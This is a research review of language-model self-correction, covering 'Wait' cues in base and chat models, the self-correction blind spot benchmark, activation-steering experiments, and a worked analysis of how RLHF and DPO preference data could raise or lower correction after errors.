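For supplied errors, the correlation between accuracy and log compute averages 0.76, so recovery improved fairly steadily during training. The correlation doesn't show how much recovery improved, because a model whose accuracy rose steadily from 1% to 3% could have the same correlation as one whose accuracy rose from 10% to 60%.

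For the models' own errors, the average is only 0.36. The models increasingly wrote that something was wrong, but often still didn't reach the right answer. In one puzzle, a 32-billion-parameter checkpoint had to count the vegetables in a list and was given reasoning that reached 10 when the answer was 12. After "Wait,", the checkpoint wrote that it had forgotten the onion, which was already in the count, and gave 11.

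The weaker results on the models' own errors may come from how the researchers chose the questions. For each model size, they kept a question only if every checkpoint got it wrong. This removed the questions that the models learned to solve during training, leaving 140 of 1,319 GSM8K questions for the 7-billion-parameter model and 68 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on such a set would probably rise slowly even if the models were as good at correcting their own errors as those of others.

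The scoring also counts some answers that are right by luck. A 13-billion-parameter checkpoint had answered 14.67 liters to a question about how much water was left in a mixture of fruit drinks after a spill. After "Wait,", it wrote that 14.67 was not a whole number and rounded it up to 15. That is the correct answer, but the checkpoint never corrected its actual mistake, which was to treat the spilled liter of orange drink as a liter of water.

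Luck probably doesn't explain the overall trend. DeepSeek-V3 was used to flag answers that explicitly acknowledged an error. Compared with human labels on three of the datasets, at least 95% of its flags were correct, but it missed between 24% and 39% of acknowledgments. On GSM8K with supplied errors, the share of items a model solved while acknowledging an error correlated with log compute at 0.86, while the share solved without an acknowledgment correlated at 0.01. Lucky answers and answers that ignore the faulty reasoning should mostly fall in the second group, which did not grow with compute.

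### What the "Wait" contributes

Essential AI repeated the GSM8K-Platinum test with supplied errors and two other endings. One had no cue at all, and the other was "Wait, I made a mistake". Even without a cue, accuracy improved with training, although the models mostly reached the right answer without mentioning the error. The explicit admission raised accuracy greatly. With "Wait," alone, accuracy fell between the two and closely matched the formula

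accuracy with "Wait," = e·b + (1 − e)·a

where e is how often the model identifies an error after "Wait,", b is its accuracy when the prompt admits a mistake, and a is its accuracy when there is no cue and it doesn't mention an error. For example, if e = 0.4, b = 0.7 and a = 0.2, accuracy with "Wait," is 0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40. A base model that begins to object therefore does about as well as one whose prompt already admits a mistake. If it doesn't object, the "Wait," makes little difference. As training continued, the models objected more often.

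This suggests that starting a correction is a large part of the difficulty for base models. The formula doesn't explain why they start one in some cases and not in others. They may start corrections more often when the error is easy to fix.

The same paper provides some of the best evidence for the theoretical argument. It compares the probabilities that each checkpoint assigned to two endings for faulty GSM8K-Platinum reasoning, the correct answer and the wrong answer that followed from the reasoning. The wrong answer was generally more probable. The gap narrowed with training and nearly vanished at some checkpoints with 32 billion parameters, but the correct answer never became clearly more probable. Base models therefore tend to continue an error, but this tendency weakens with training, and a single word can often overcome it.

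With two "Wait," cues, later training checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model also needed fewer words to solve a given number of problems. The researchers then tested how well Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters corrected errors supplied to them. Larger models were more accurate, but Qwen2.5 may not be typical of base models.

### Self-checking that base models write by themselves

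Interest in unprompted self-checking grew after DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which it made by applying RLVR directly to a base model. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero began to re-examine its own work during this training, a change that became known as the "aha moment". Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, looked for the same behavior in base models before any reinforcement learning. For each of several models, they sampled eight answers to each of 500 mathematics questions at each of ten randomness settings, then searched the resulting 40,000 answers for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again".

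The Qwen2.5 models used self-checking phrases most often, and Llama-3.1-8B didn't use any. Some of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's self-checks confirmed a correct result, and others fixed a wrong one. But in one case the model changed a correct answer of 12 to 4, and in another it kept checking and never gave an answer. In the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of the self-checking phrases appeared in answers that ended up wrong.

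That doesn't show self-checking made the answers worse, because a model may check itself more on hard questions, which it is also more likely to get wrong. Liu and colleagues also counted every occurrence of a phrase, so one wrong answer stuck in a loop could add many to the total for wrong answers. A better test would start from the same faulty prefix and compare V with and without a self-check.

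*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the group's search to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero. This time the group combined a phrase search with judgments by GPT-4o-mini. Nearly all the base models showed some self-checking, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, which wrote in one answer, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Llama models often used "think again", although the earlier search had found nothing in Llama-3.1-8B, so counts of self-checking clearly depend on how researchers look for it. The paper tested only R1-Zero, after reinforcement learning, for a link between self-checking and higher accuracy, so it doesn't settle whether self-checking helps base models.

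DeepSeek-V3-Base is better evidence than Qwen2.5 about what text prediction alone can teach. Without a chat template, it was the least likely of the tested models to answer the question instead of continuing the text, while the Qwen2.5 models answered every time. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 on five mathematics benchmarks with no template and 23.8 with four worked examples. Liu and colleagues suspect that its text-prediction training included questions joined to their answers, which would resemble supervised fine-tuning. Some of its self-checking could have come from the same data.

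Self-checking can be rare even in Qwen2.5. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found it in about 0.6% of the 1.5-billion-parameter base model's answers on MATH-500. They then gave the base model reasoning from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model made from that base model, cut off just before the reasoning model wrote "wait". The base model then wrote a self-check in 18.6% of cases, while the reasoning model did so in almost all of them.

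The increase shows that the preceding text strongly affects whether a base model checks itself. It is weaker evidence about error correction, because reasoning models often write "wait" when nothing is wrong. In an example from the paper, the reasoning model correctly converted a point to polar coordinates, then stopped to check it again. The style of the text may also explain part of the increase, as it did when Wang and colleagues started a base model's answer with "Okay".

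### A direction that triggers backtracking

Researchers can also experiment on a model's internal workings to look for an ability it rarely uses. As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A direction is a fixed list of numbers of the same length. If a layer had only three activations, adding the direction (1, 0, −2) would always raise the first by 1 and lower the third by 2. If adding a direction reliably changes what the model writes, researchers can use it to steer the model.

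Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, looked for a direction in activation space that causes backtracking. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, a base model, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model made by training the base model on DeepSeek R1's outputs. The reasoning model answered 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where the reasoning model backtracked. The researchers then ran the base model on the same text. To calculate the direction, they took the base model's average activations about 8 to 13 tokens before backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence, and subtracted its average activations across the whole text.

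Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations at the tenth of its 32 layers made the model write "wait" and "hmm" much more often. A direction computed from the reasoning model itself worked about as well, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 (identical directions would score 1). Neither direction made the base model backtrack.

The direction doesn't seem to work by simply making the word "wait" more probable. A calculation of its direct effect on the probabilities of words like "wait" showed no significant increase. Random noise also made the reasoning model write "wait" more often, but the direction had a clearly larger effect.

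Ward and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents something that reasoning training later turns into a trigger for backtracking. It seems more likely that this is some feature of the text, perhaps uncertainty, than a hidden ability to backtrack. If the base model had the whole mechanism and only needed something to activate it, adding the direction should have caused backtracking there too.

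The evidence comes from one pair of models and mostly from counting words. As the steering became stronger, the share of sentences with "wait" that GPT-4o also classified as backtracking fell from 63% to 48%, so some of the extra "waits" may not have been real backtracking. The direction was also active in much ordinary text, and the reasoning model sometimes backtracked without it, so the direction is probably only one part of the mechanism.

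Zhu, Jiang and colleagues report a different result for Qwen2.5, where a similar direction could raise or lower self-checking in both the base model and the reasoning model. The results may differ because Qwen2.5 already has the connection that Llama lacks. Qwen2.5 produced the most self-checking in the search by Liu and colleagues, while Llama-3.1-8B produced none in their first search.

If preference fine-tuning reduces a model's ability to recover from its mistakes, the loss should be easiest to see after a cue such as "Wait,". A base model that checks itself in only 0.6% of its answers without a cue can hardly do so less often after fine-tuning, but base models correct many more errors after "Wait,". A study that gave no cue could therefore miss a large loss of ability. Chat models also correct more of their errors after "Wait,", so at least some of this ability survives post-training.

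## Why chat models correct a user's error but not their own

Chat models often correct a user's mistake but leave the same mistake in their own answer. Tsui's Self-Correction Bench (2025, revised 2026) measures this difference. It is good evidence that chat models fail to use an ability they have, but much weaker evidence that preference fine-tuning is the reason.

### The same error in two places

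Each item in the benchmark pairs a question with a wrong answer. In one version, the wrong answer follows the question in the user's message. In the other, the same text begins the model's own reply, and the model continues from there. Tsui scores each version by whether the model ends with the right answer.

The easiest of the three datasets has trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, with answers that are off by one or reversed. For the second, GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake into solutions to school mathematics problems. The third has harder problems and mistakes that a language model made while solving them. One problem is to count the ways 5 Democrats, 5 Republicans and 1 independent can sit around a table if each party sits together. The model counted 60 orders within each five-person party instead of 120, so it got 7,200 instead of 28,800.

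Tsui tested 14 open chat models, always taking the most probable next token. These are their average accuracies:

| Dataset | Items | After the user's error | After the model's own error | After its own error and "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 286 | 0.910 | 0.499 | 0.957 |
| School mathematics | 1,313 | 0.881 | 0.183 | 0.796 |
| Harder mathematics | 448 | 0.620 | 0.200 | 0.504 |

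Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the responses. On a sample of 238, it and two other models all gave the same verdict 95% of the time.

Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after the model's own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.652 on school mathematics when the error was the user's and 0.019 when it was the model's own. Its blind spot, the share of its success that it loses when the error moves into its own answer, is 1 − 0.019/0.652, or 97%. A version that Tsui fine-tuned further scored 0.556 and 0.363, for a blind spot of 35%. The average blind spot over all 14 models and three datasets is 64.5%.

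Recovery rates vary widely between models. On the trivial questions, Llama-4-Scout recovered from 97.6% of its own errors, while Qwen3-14B, with its reasoning mode off, recovered from 0.4%. Two proprietary models had smaller blind spots than the average, at 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. The problem also appears outside mathematics. Tsui tested models on some of the faulty PaLM 2 answers collected by Tyen and colleagues. On puzzles about tracking objects as people swap them, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 99.6% of the time when the faulty reasoning appeared in the user's message and 9.6% when it appeared in the model's own response.

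The blind spot is a ratio, so it can be large even when it affects few answers. On the harder mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 0.181 after the user's errors and 0.020 after its own. Its blind spot was therefore 0.89, although the two scores differed by only 16 percentage points.

### Reopening a finished answer

The two versions of an item differ in whether the model has to write more, as well as in who made the mistake. A chat model has to reply to a user's message, and a wrong answer in that message gives it something to respond to. After its own "The answer is 3.", the model in Tsui's example ends its turn. The faulty solution to the seating problem also ends with a total. To correct such an error, the model has to keep writing after an answer that already looks complete. But after an error in the middle of a calculation, such as "17 × 6 = 112.", the model will write more text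 anyway.

The blind spot could therefore arise because the model tends to stop, as well as because it tends not to contradict its own text. Tsui acknowledges that the benchmark can't separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of where it appears in the conversation, and limits the claim to conversational role.

In a second experiment, models did not have the option of stopping. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, left a wrong claim such as "5 × 16 = 96" in a model's own reasoning and then asked the model to audit the work. In the other conditions, they made the same request but also repeated the claim verbatim in a user message, a tool's output or a block of stored memory. They counted a correction only if the model named the wrong claim and rejected it.

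Repeating a wrong claim outside the model's own reasoning, in whichever role was most effective, significantly raised the rate of explicit correction in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, by 23 to 93 percentage points. In mathematics problems, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the claim when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning, but rejected it in 86.7% of cases when it also appeared as stored memory. Repeating the claim as a tool's output raised the rate by only 3.3 points, or one case out of 30.

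Chen and colleagues conclude that role labels cause most of the failure to flag errors, but their comparison doesn't quite establish this. The repeated copy also singles out the one wrong claim, and Tyen and colleagues had found that locating an error was the hard part. In a follow-up on Qwen2.5-72B, setting the claim apart without a role label produced some of the increase in flagged errors, and adding the label produced more. Each setting had only 30 items.

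The experiment is more informative about whether models flag an error than about whether they recover from it. The models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the wrong claim, so relabeling mainly made them acknowledge errors that did not affect the outcome. Tsui's scoring counts the final answer, so it emphasizes recovery over flagging.

### What the training data lack

Tsui's main explanation is that the post-training data for chat models contains few corrections. To test this, Tsui counted seven correction markers, including "Wait", "But" and "Hmm", in several public datasets. The median example contained none in four datasets of ordinary example answers and in UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI preference judgments. At the 95th percentile, an example in these datasets contained only one. The median was 30 in Mixture-of-Thoughts and 170 in OpenThoughts3, two large collections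 of reasoning traces.

These counts exaggerate the difference somewhat, because they are totals per example and reasoning traces are much longer than ordinary answers. "But" and "However" also mark many contrasts that aren't corrections. Still, a chat dataset can't contain many visible corrections if more than three quarters of its examples contain none of these words.

UltraFeedback matters most here because developers use it for preference training. When neither answer in a pair contains a correction, the comparison doesn't directly teach a model whether correcting a mistake is good or bad, so such pairs could suppress correction only indirectly. Tsui suggests that people prefer polished answers to answers that contain a mistake and its repair. This is plausible, but the marker counts don't test it.

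Tsui then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces from Mixture-of-Thoughts, which reduced its average blind spot from 0.90 to 0.22. More than 98% of the traces came from outside mathematics, yet the model also improved on the mathematical datasets, so it seems to have learned to correct errors in general.

The blind spot shrank partly because accuracy after the user's errors in school mathematics fell from 0.652 to 0.556. If that accuracy had stayed at 0.652, the blind spot would have been 0.44 instead of 0.35. But most of the improvement is real, because accuracy after the model's own errors rose from 0.019 to 0.363.

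DeepSeek did something similar on a much larger scale when it trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on reasoning traces to make DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The blind spots on the three datasets fell from 0.46, 0.69 and 0.32 to 0.11, −0.03 and −0.05. The negative values mean that the model did slightly better after its own errors. DeepSeek used supervised fine-tuning on a finished chat model, so the earlier training had not destroyed its ability to correct its own errors. Tsui's comparison for the 8-billion-parameter version is less useful because DeepSeek built that model on the Llama-3.1-8B base model, and Tsui compares it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was trained separately from the same base.

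Tsui's results show that adding traces with corrections to the training data reduces the blind spot. Tsui calls them causal evidence that the composition of the data creates it, but they don't establish that a lack of corrections in post-training is the cause. A base model might already have had the same weakness, and later training might not have repaired it.

### A direction for whose turn it is

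Tsui also looked for the blind spot inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the kind of steering that Ward and colleagues used for backtracking. Tsui recorded the activations at the last token of each error, once with the error in the model's answer and once with it in the user's message. The average difference between the two sets of activations gave a direction that encodes conversational role. Subtracting a multiple of this direction makes the model process its own error more like a user's.

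On school mathematics, this raised accuracy after the model's own errors:

| Model | No steering | Strength 3 | Strength 5 | Same errors from the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.019 | 0.258 | 0.314 | 0.652 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.190 | 0.314 | 0.608 | 0.895 |

A random direction of the same size had almost no effect, so the role direction does influence correction. Tsui calls it a gate, which seems too strong because steering closed only 47% of the gap for Llama and 59% for Qwen, even at strength 5. But on the trivial questions, the random direction reduced Llama's accuracy from 0.136 to zero at strengths 2 and 3, so disturbing the activations at all can evidently suppress correction there.

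At steering strength 5, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens an assistant's turn and then corrected the error. Steering may work partly by making the model begin a new reply, which would fit the idea that chat models have trouble returning to a finished one.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) gives a mathematical account in which the blind spot appears when the spectral radius, a measure of how strongly errors grow during generation, is at least 1. But the proof treats only the user's error as fixed text, while the benchmark inserts both the user's error and the model's own that way. The paper's condition for when "Wait" works also cannot be met when the spectral radius is at least 1, which is where its own estimates place the models with a blind spot.

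### What "Wait" changes

Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% without any training. On the trivial questions, the models then did better with their own errors than they had with the user's. "But" and "However" also helped, but less, with accuracies of about 0.61 and 0.60 on school mathematics, against 0.80 for "Wait". Tsui chose "Wait" because reasoning models often use it unprompted. After errors in school mathematics, QwQ-32B began with "Wait," in 72.5% of its continuations.

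"Wait" must work largely by some means other than shifting the model toward the state it is in when it reads a user's message. Tsui found that the word moved the activations along the role direction only as much as steering at strength 0.09 in Llama and 0.01 in Qwen, far below the strengths that had raised accuracy. Tsui suspects that "Wait" relies on associations from pretraining. The base models that Essential AI tested also corrected errors after "Wait,", which makes this likely.

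The cue seems to work only in the right position. Chen and colleagues put "Wait," before the repeated wrong claim in the user's message, rather than after it. This rarely did better than repeating the claim alone, and in 8 of the 12 settings the rate of explicit correction was lower.

With "Wait", chat models came close to reasoning models on the benchmark. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 0.567 to 0.902, compared with 0.908 for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-32B rose from 0.045 to 0.793 with its reasoning mode off, and scored 0.894 with it on. On problems of this difficulty, reasoning training may help models recover in large part by making them more likely to start a correction.

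However, every item in the benchmark contains an error, so "Wait" is always a good hint. After a correct answer, the same word might lead a model to replace it with a wrong one, but the benchmark can't measure this effect because it includes no correct answers. "Wait" also stops the model from ending its turn. A control with a neutral word that keeps the answer going, such as "So", would help separate the effect of continuing from the effect of doubt.

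### Errors the models made themselves

Even in the third dataset, the mistakes came from another model. Tsui therefore ran a separate test with mistakes that three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected in existing benchmarks. Because the sample includes only uncorrected mistakes, accuracy after the model's own error is zero, and the formula would give a blind spot of 1 whenever the model corrected even one error from the user. Tsui instead measured how many of the errors a model caught when they appeared in the user's message.

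The models caught few of their own errors, between 4.3% and 10.8% depending on the model and the type of question. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct caught 9.9% in one set of mathematics problems and 4.3% in another. Leaving out the two hardest sources of problems in the first set raised the range for that set from 6.1–9.9% to 10.5–12.5%.

This effect is much smaller than the 64.5% figure makes it seem. Suppose a model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong and would catch 10% of those errors if the user had made them. If it caught its own errors at the same rate, it would fix 30 answers and its accuracy would rise from 70% to 73%. The model might lack the knowledge to fix the other 270, or it might need a different cue to find them.

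Tsui treats the 4.3–10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models knew enough to catch. The true share probably depends heavily on the model and the questions. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 recognized most of its own false claims, but they had picked questions that tended to produce such claims. On ordinary mathematics problems, small models seem to have the ability to correct only a minority of the errors they leave uncorrected.

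### Returning to the topic without a cue

Chat models do occasionally interrupt themselves. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five chat models to explain everyday and technical subjects while steering their activations toward an unrelated concept. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while being steered toward body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and turned to probability, although the new explanation included a stray reference to optics.

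A judge model divided each response into attempts wherever the tested model announced a restart, and scored each attempt for relevance. With steering, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of responses and ended with a better attempt in 3.8%. The other four models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, did so in under 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. The method misses unannounced returns to the topic, so the real rates could be higher.

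Wrong text already in an answer can be enough to make a model restart, so the restarts don't necessarily show that the model detects interference with its activations. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model an answer that already began off topic, it restarted in only 7–13.5% of cases, even though about 95% of those restarts succeeded.

Instructing models to stop and get back on track if they drifted off topic increased restarts under steering from 7.4% to 31.7%, and successful restarts from 3.8% to 14.8%. The share of restarts that succeeded stayed about the same, so the cue, like "Wait", mainly affected whether the model started a correction. These results don't show which training stage is responsible, because all five models were instruction-tuned, and the largest differed from the others in training and architecture as well as size.

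### Which stage of training is responsible

All 14 models in the main results of Tsui's paper are post-trained. The paper calls several models "base models", but these are chat models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3, or Qwen3 models with reasoning turned off. The benchmark therefore can't show whether the blind spot was smaller, larger or absent before post-training.

Part of the failure to self-correct seems to exist before post-training, since Essential AI's base models also tended to continue an error unless they had a cue. The effect of conversational role more likely comes from post-training, because that is mainly where a model learns to treat the user's text differently from its own.

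Either supervised or preference fine-tuning could have taught that distinction, and Tsui doesn't separate their effects. Both kinds of data contain similar numbers of correction markers, and the fine-tuning experiment starts from a model that has already been post-trained. Running the benchmark on the SFT and DPO checkpoints of Tülu 3 or Olmo 3, with and without "Wait", would be an easy first test. If preference training suppresses self-correction, it should lower accuracy after the model's own errors but not after the user's.

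Qwen3 complicates the idea that later reinforcement learning repairs the problem. The same weights, already trained with reinforcement learning, can answer with or without long reasoning, depending on the prompt format. After its own errors, Qwen3-32B averaged 0.894 with reasoning on but only 0.045 with it off. The reinforcement learning may never have affected direct answers, or the blind spot may have returned when Qwen's developers fine-tuned the model again to combine the two modes.

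## How preference training changes what a model writes after an error

The formulas behind RLHF and DPO don't by themselves make a model more or less likely to correct itself after a mistake. Whether preference training contributes to the blind spot depends on which answers developers compare and which ones raters choose.

### The RLHF objective

In RLHF, a reward model gives each answer y to a question q a score R(q,y). Developers usually assume that a rater prefers answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ(R(q,y_w) − R(q,y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if y_w scores 1 higher, it is 73%. Developers fit the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

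Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model π to maximize

average of R(q,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over answers that π itself writes, and π_ref is the starting model, normally the SFT model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures drift. It is the average of log π(y|q) − log π_ref(y|q) over the same answers. The number β sets the price of drifting. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, and without a penalty the model could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

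This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|q) = π_ref(y|q) · exp(R(q,y)/β) / Z(q)

where Z(q) just makes the probabilities sum to 1. Now take two answers that both begin "17 × 6 = 112.", one of which corrects the error while the other does not. Dividing one formula by the other removes Z(q) and the probability of the shared opening. If these are the only two ways to continue,

odds of correcting after training = odds before × exp((R_corrected − R_uncorrected)/β)

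Suppose the starting model corrects this error 30% of the time and β is 0.05. The rate rises to 76% if the corrected answer scores 0.1 higher than the uncorrected one, and falls to 5% if it scores 0.1 lower.

In this formula, the model's chance of correcting a mistake depends only on how correcting it scores compared with not correcting it. The score of a clean answer, one that never contained the mistake, does not appear. Raters who prefer clean answers to corrected ones therefore make the mistake less likely, but at the exact solution they don't make the model any less likely to correct a mistake it has made. Real training uses limited data and stops well short of the exact solution, so the formula is a guide to the direction of the effect but is little help in estimating its size.

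### The DPO loss and what cancels in it

DPO aims at the same solution without a separate reward model. For each pair, it minimizes

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y_w|q)/π_ref(y_w|q)) − log(π(y_l|q)/π_ref(y_l|q)) ] )

Here y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of y_w, relative to the starting model, by more than it raises that of y_l. The gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss increases fastest, is

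∇loss = −β · w · [ ∇log π(y_w|q) − ∇log π(y_l|q) ]

Training moves the weights the opposite way, so it pushes the probability of y_w up and that of y_l down. The factor w is σ(R̂(y_l) − R̂(y_w)), where R̂(y) = β log(π(y|q)/π_ref(y|q)) is the score implied by the model's probabilities. At the start of training, π equals π_ref, so w is 0.5. It rises toward 1 as the model scores y_l further above y_w, which is the wrong order, and falls toward 0 as the model scores y_w further above y_l.

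Suppose both answers begin with the same prefix p and then continue differently, as c_w and c_l. The log-probability of each answer is the log-probability of p plus that of its continuation, so

log π(y_w|q) − log π(y_l|q) = log π(c_w|q,p) − log π(c_l|q,p)

The same happens with π_ref. If p contains an error, the pair directly trains only what the model writes after p, not the probability of the error itself. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) derive the same result token by token in *TAB-PO*, for models that extract structured records from text. They add that identical tokens after the point of divergence don't cancel, because they follow different text.

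*Marco-o1 v2* (2025), a project on training smaller reasoning models, builds its pairs from branches of one search tree and masks the shared tokens out of the loss. Masking should make no difference in the standard loss, where those tokens cancel. It can matter in versions that divide each answer's log-probability by its length, as Fodeh and colleagues do because their outputs vary widely in length. If a corrected answer of 20 tokens is preferred to an uncorrected one of 10, the shared prefix's log-probability gets a net weight of 1/20 − 1/10 = −0.05, so training makes the error in that prefix slightly less likely.

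If neither answer in any pair contains the error, the loss doesn't depend on what the model would write after it. Training can still change that behavior, because the model uses the same weights for all its output, but the data doesn't determine the direction of the change. This is probably the most common case. In the Olmo 3 Instruct line, self-correction appeared in 1.0% of answers after SFT. If developers drew pairs of independent answers from such a model, about 98% of the pairs would contain no self-correction.

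### Two pairs with opposite effects

The arithmetic example can show both directions. Suppose again that a model slips in 20% of its answers, here by writing 112, and corrects the slip in 30% of those cases. Suppose also that each choice has its own parameter, the log-odds, which is log(0.2/0.8) = −1.386 for the slip and log(0.3/0.7) = −0.847 for the correction. Take one step of DPO training, with w = 0.5 and a learning rate that makes the step size times β equal to 1.

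In the first pair, raters prefer "17 × 6 = 102. 102 + 8 = 110." to "17 × 6 = 112. Wait, 17 × 6 is 102. So 102 + 8 = 110." The training step makes both the slip and the correction in the rejected answer less likely. The log-odds of the slip fall by 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which lowers the slip rate from 20% to 13.2%. The probability of not correcting is 0.7, so the log-odds of the correction fall by 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the correction rate drops from 30% to 23.2%.

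In the second pair, both answers contain the mistaken 112, so the slip cancels out of the comparison. Raters prefer the answer that corrects it. Training on this preference raises the log-odds of correcting by 0.5, which lifts the correction rate from 30% to 41.4%.

Two other pairs are worth adding. One compares a clean answer with an uncorrected one, and the other compares just the right step, "17 × 6 = 102.", with just the wrong step, "17 × 6 = 112."

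| Preferred / rejected | Slip rate | Correction rate after a slip | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.860 |
| Clean / corrected | 0.132 | 0.232 | 0.899 |
| Corrected / uncorrected | 0.200 | 0.414 | 0.883 |
| Clean / uncorrected | 0.132 | 0.332 | 0.912 |
| Right step / wrong step | 0.132 | 0.300 | 0.908 |

The pair that lowers the correction rate still raises accuracy, and by more than the pair that teaches correction. The ordinary pair of a right answer and a wrong one slightly raises the correction rate, because it makes "112 + 8 = 120" less likely after the slip. In this example, the correction is the only other possible continuation, so it gains the lost probability. A real model could shift that probability to another wrong continuation.

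The last row corresponds to Step-DPO, which starts each pair from a correct prefix and compares a correct next step with an incorrect one. According to *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), Step-DPO's designers were concerned that rejecting a whole answer also penalizes the correct steps before the first error. Steps that both answers share word for word cancel, which reduces this penalty. Correct steps after the error, including any correction, don't cancel. Step-DPO avoids penalizing these later steps, but it also trains nothing that follows the error, so it teaches a model to avoid mistakes without teaching it to recover from them.

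That limit comes from the choice of prefixes. *GPO* (2025) proves that DPO on pairs of next steps has the same solution as a form of reinforcement learning that weights each step by exp(A/β), as long as preferences follow the advantage A, which is how much the step improves the expected outcome. The theorem covers any prefix that the starting model writes, including faulty ones. In the example, the expected outcome V is 0.30 after "17 × 6 = 112." A correction raises V to 1, an advantage of 0.7, while continuing without a correction lowers it to 0, an advantage of −0.3. Step-level pairs starting from this prefix would therefore teach the model to correct the error, and some developers now build such pairs.

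Other work deliberately removes recovery from the training signal. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) labels each reasoning step by how often sampled continuations from it succeed, which is an estimate of V. It then discounts successes in which a later step corrected that step. The adjusted label reflects the step's correctness more accurately but carries less information about whether the model could have recovered from a mistake there.

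Real models don't have a separate parameter for each choice, so a training step that makes one token more likely can make another less likely. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyzes pairs of answers that differ in a single token. If that token comes last, DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. If it comes in the middle, both answers will probably become less likely after a training step, although the preferred token still becomes more likely at the point where they diverge. This is fairly encouraging for the second pair, because its answers diverge at "Wait."

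However, Fodeh and colleagues show that the gap between the two answers can grow while an important preferred token becomes less likely. If "Wait" lost 0.2 in log-probability and the words after it gained 0.5, the pair would count as an improvement of 0.3, although the model would start fewer corrections. In their work on structured records, they added a term that supports preferred tokens with low probability. Setting its confidence threshold too low lowered scores by an average of 18.3 points on one dataset and 4.3 on another. Those tasks didn't involve self-correction, but rare tokens such as "Wait" are the kind this term supports.

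### Which answers raters prefer

No study seems to have asked people to choose between an answer with no errors, one that makes a reasoning error and visibly corrects it, and one that leaves the same error in place. The claim that raters punish visible corrections is therefore an assumption. Even if raters do prefer error-free answers to corrected ones, the effect of training would also depend on how often the preference data pairs a corrected answer with an error-free one, and how often with an uncorrected one.

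Suppose developers draw two independent answers from the model in the example. Then 9.6% of pairs set a clean answer against a corrected one, 22.4% set a clean answer against an uncorrected one, and 1.7% set a corrected answer against an uncorrected one. If raters always rank clean above corrected and corrected above uncorrected, the average push on the log-odds of correcting is

0.096 × (−0.35) + 0.224 × 0.15 + 0.0168 × 0.5 = +0.0084

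The first two terms cancel exactly, as the RLHF solution implies. The small remainder comes only from the rare pairs in which both answers contain the slip, and it favors correction.

If raters don't notice the uncorrected error, they choose at random between the clean answer and the uncorrected one, and they presumably prefer the uncorrected answer to the corrected one, because the correction makes the mistake obvious. The middle term becomes zero, the last changes sign, and the average push becomes −0.042, five times as large as before and against correction. In this example, the push favors correction only if raters notice more than 1/(1 + s) of the uncorrected errors, where s is the slip rate. That threshold is 83% when s = 0.20 and 98% when s = 0.02. If preference training suppresses correction, the most likely reason may be that raters miss errors in fluent text rather than that they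 dislike corrections.

Developers also often reuse public preference datasets, as Rafailov and colleagues note. The answers then come from other models, so the first two terms may not cancel.

The closest studies of people concern customer service and casual conversation. Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch (2024), in *Imperfectly Human*, tested agents that made a typo and then corrected it. In one experiment, 301 people saw a screenshot of an agent's greeting. They expected more help from an agent that had corrected a typo than from one that had made none (5.12 versus 4.02 on a seven-point scale). In a live chat, the difference was smaller (4.91 versus 4.70) and not statistically significant. But in a pilot, 403 people predicted that customers would be much less interested in dealing with an agent that made and corrected typos (3.80) than with one that made none (5.76). A rater comparing two finished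 answers may be more like the people in the pilot, who judged from outside, than like someone in the middle of a chat. A typo is also weak evidence of whether an agent can reason.

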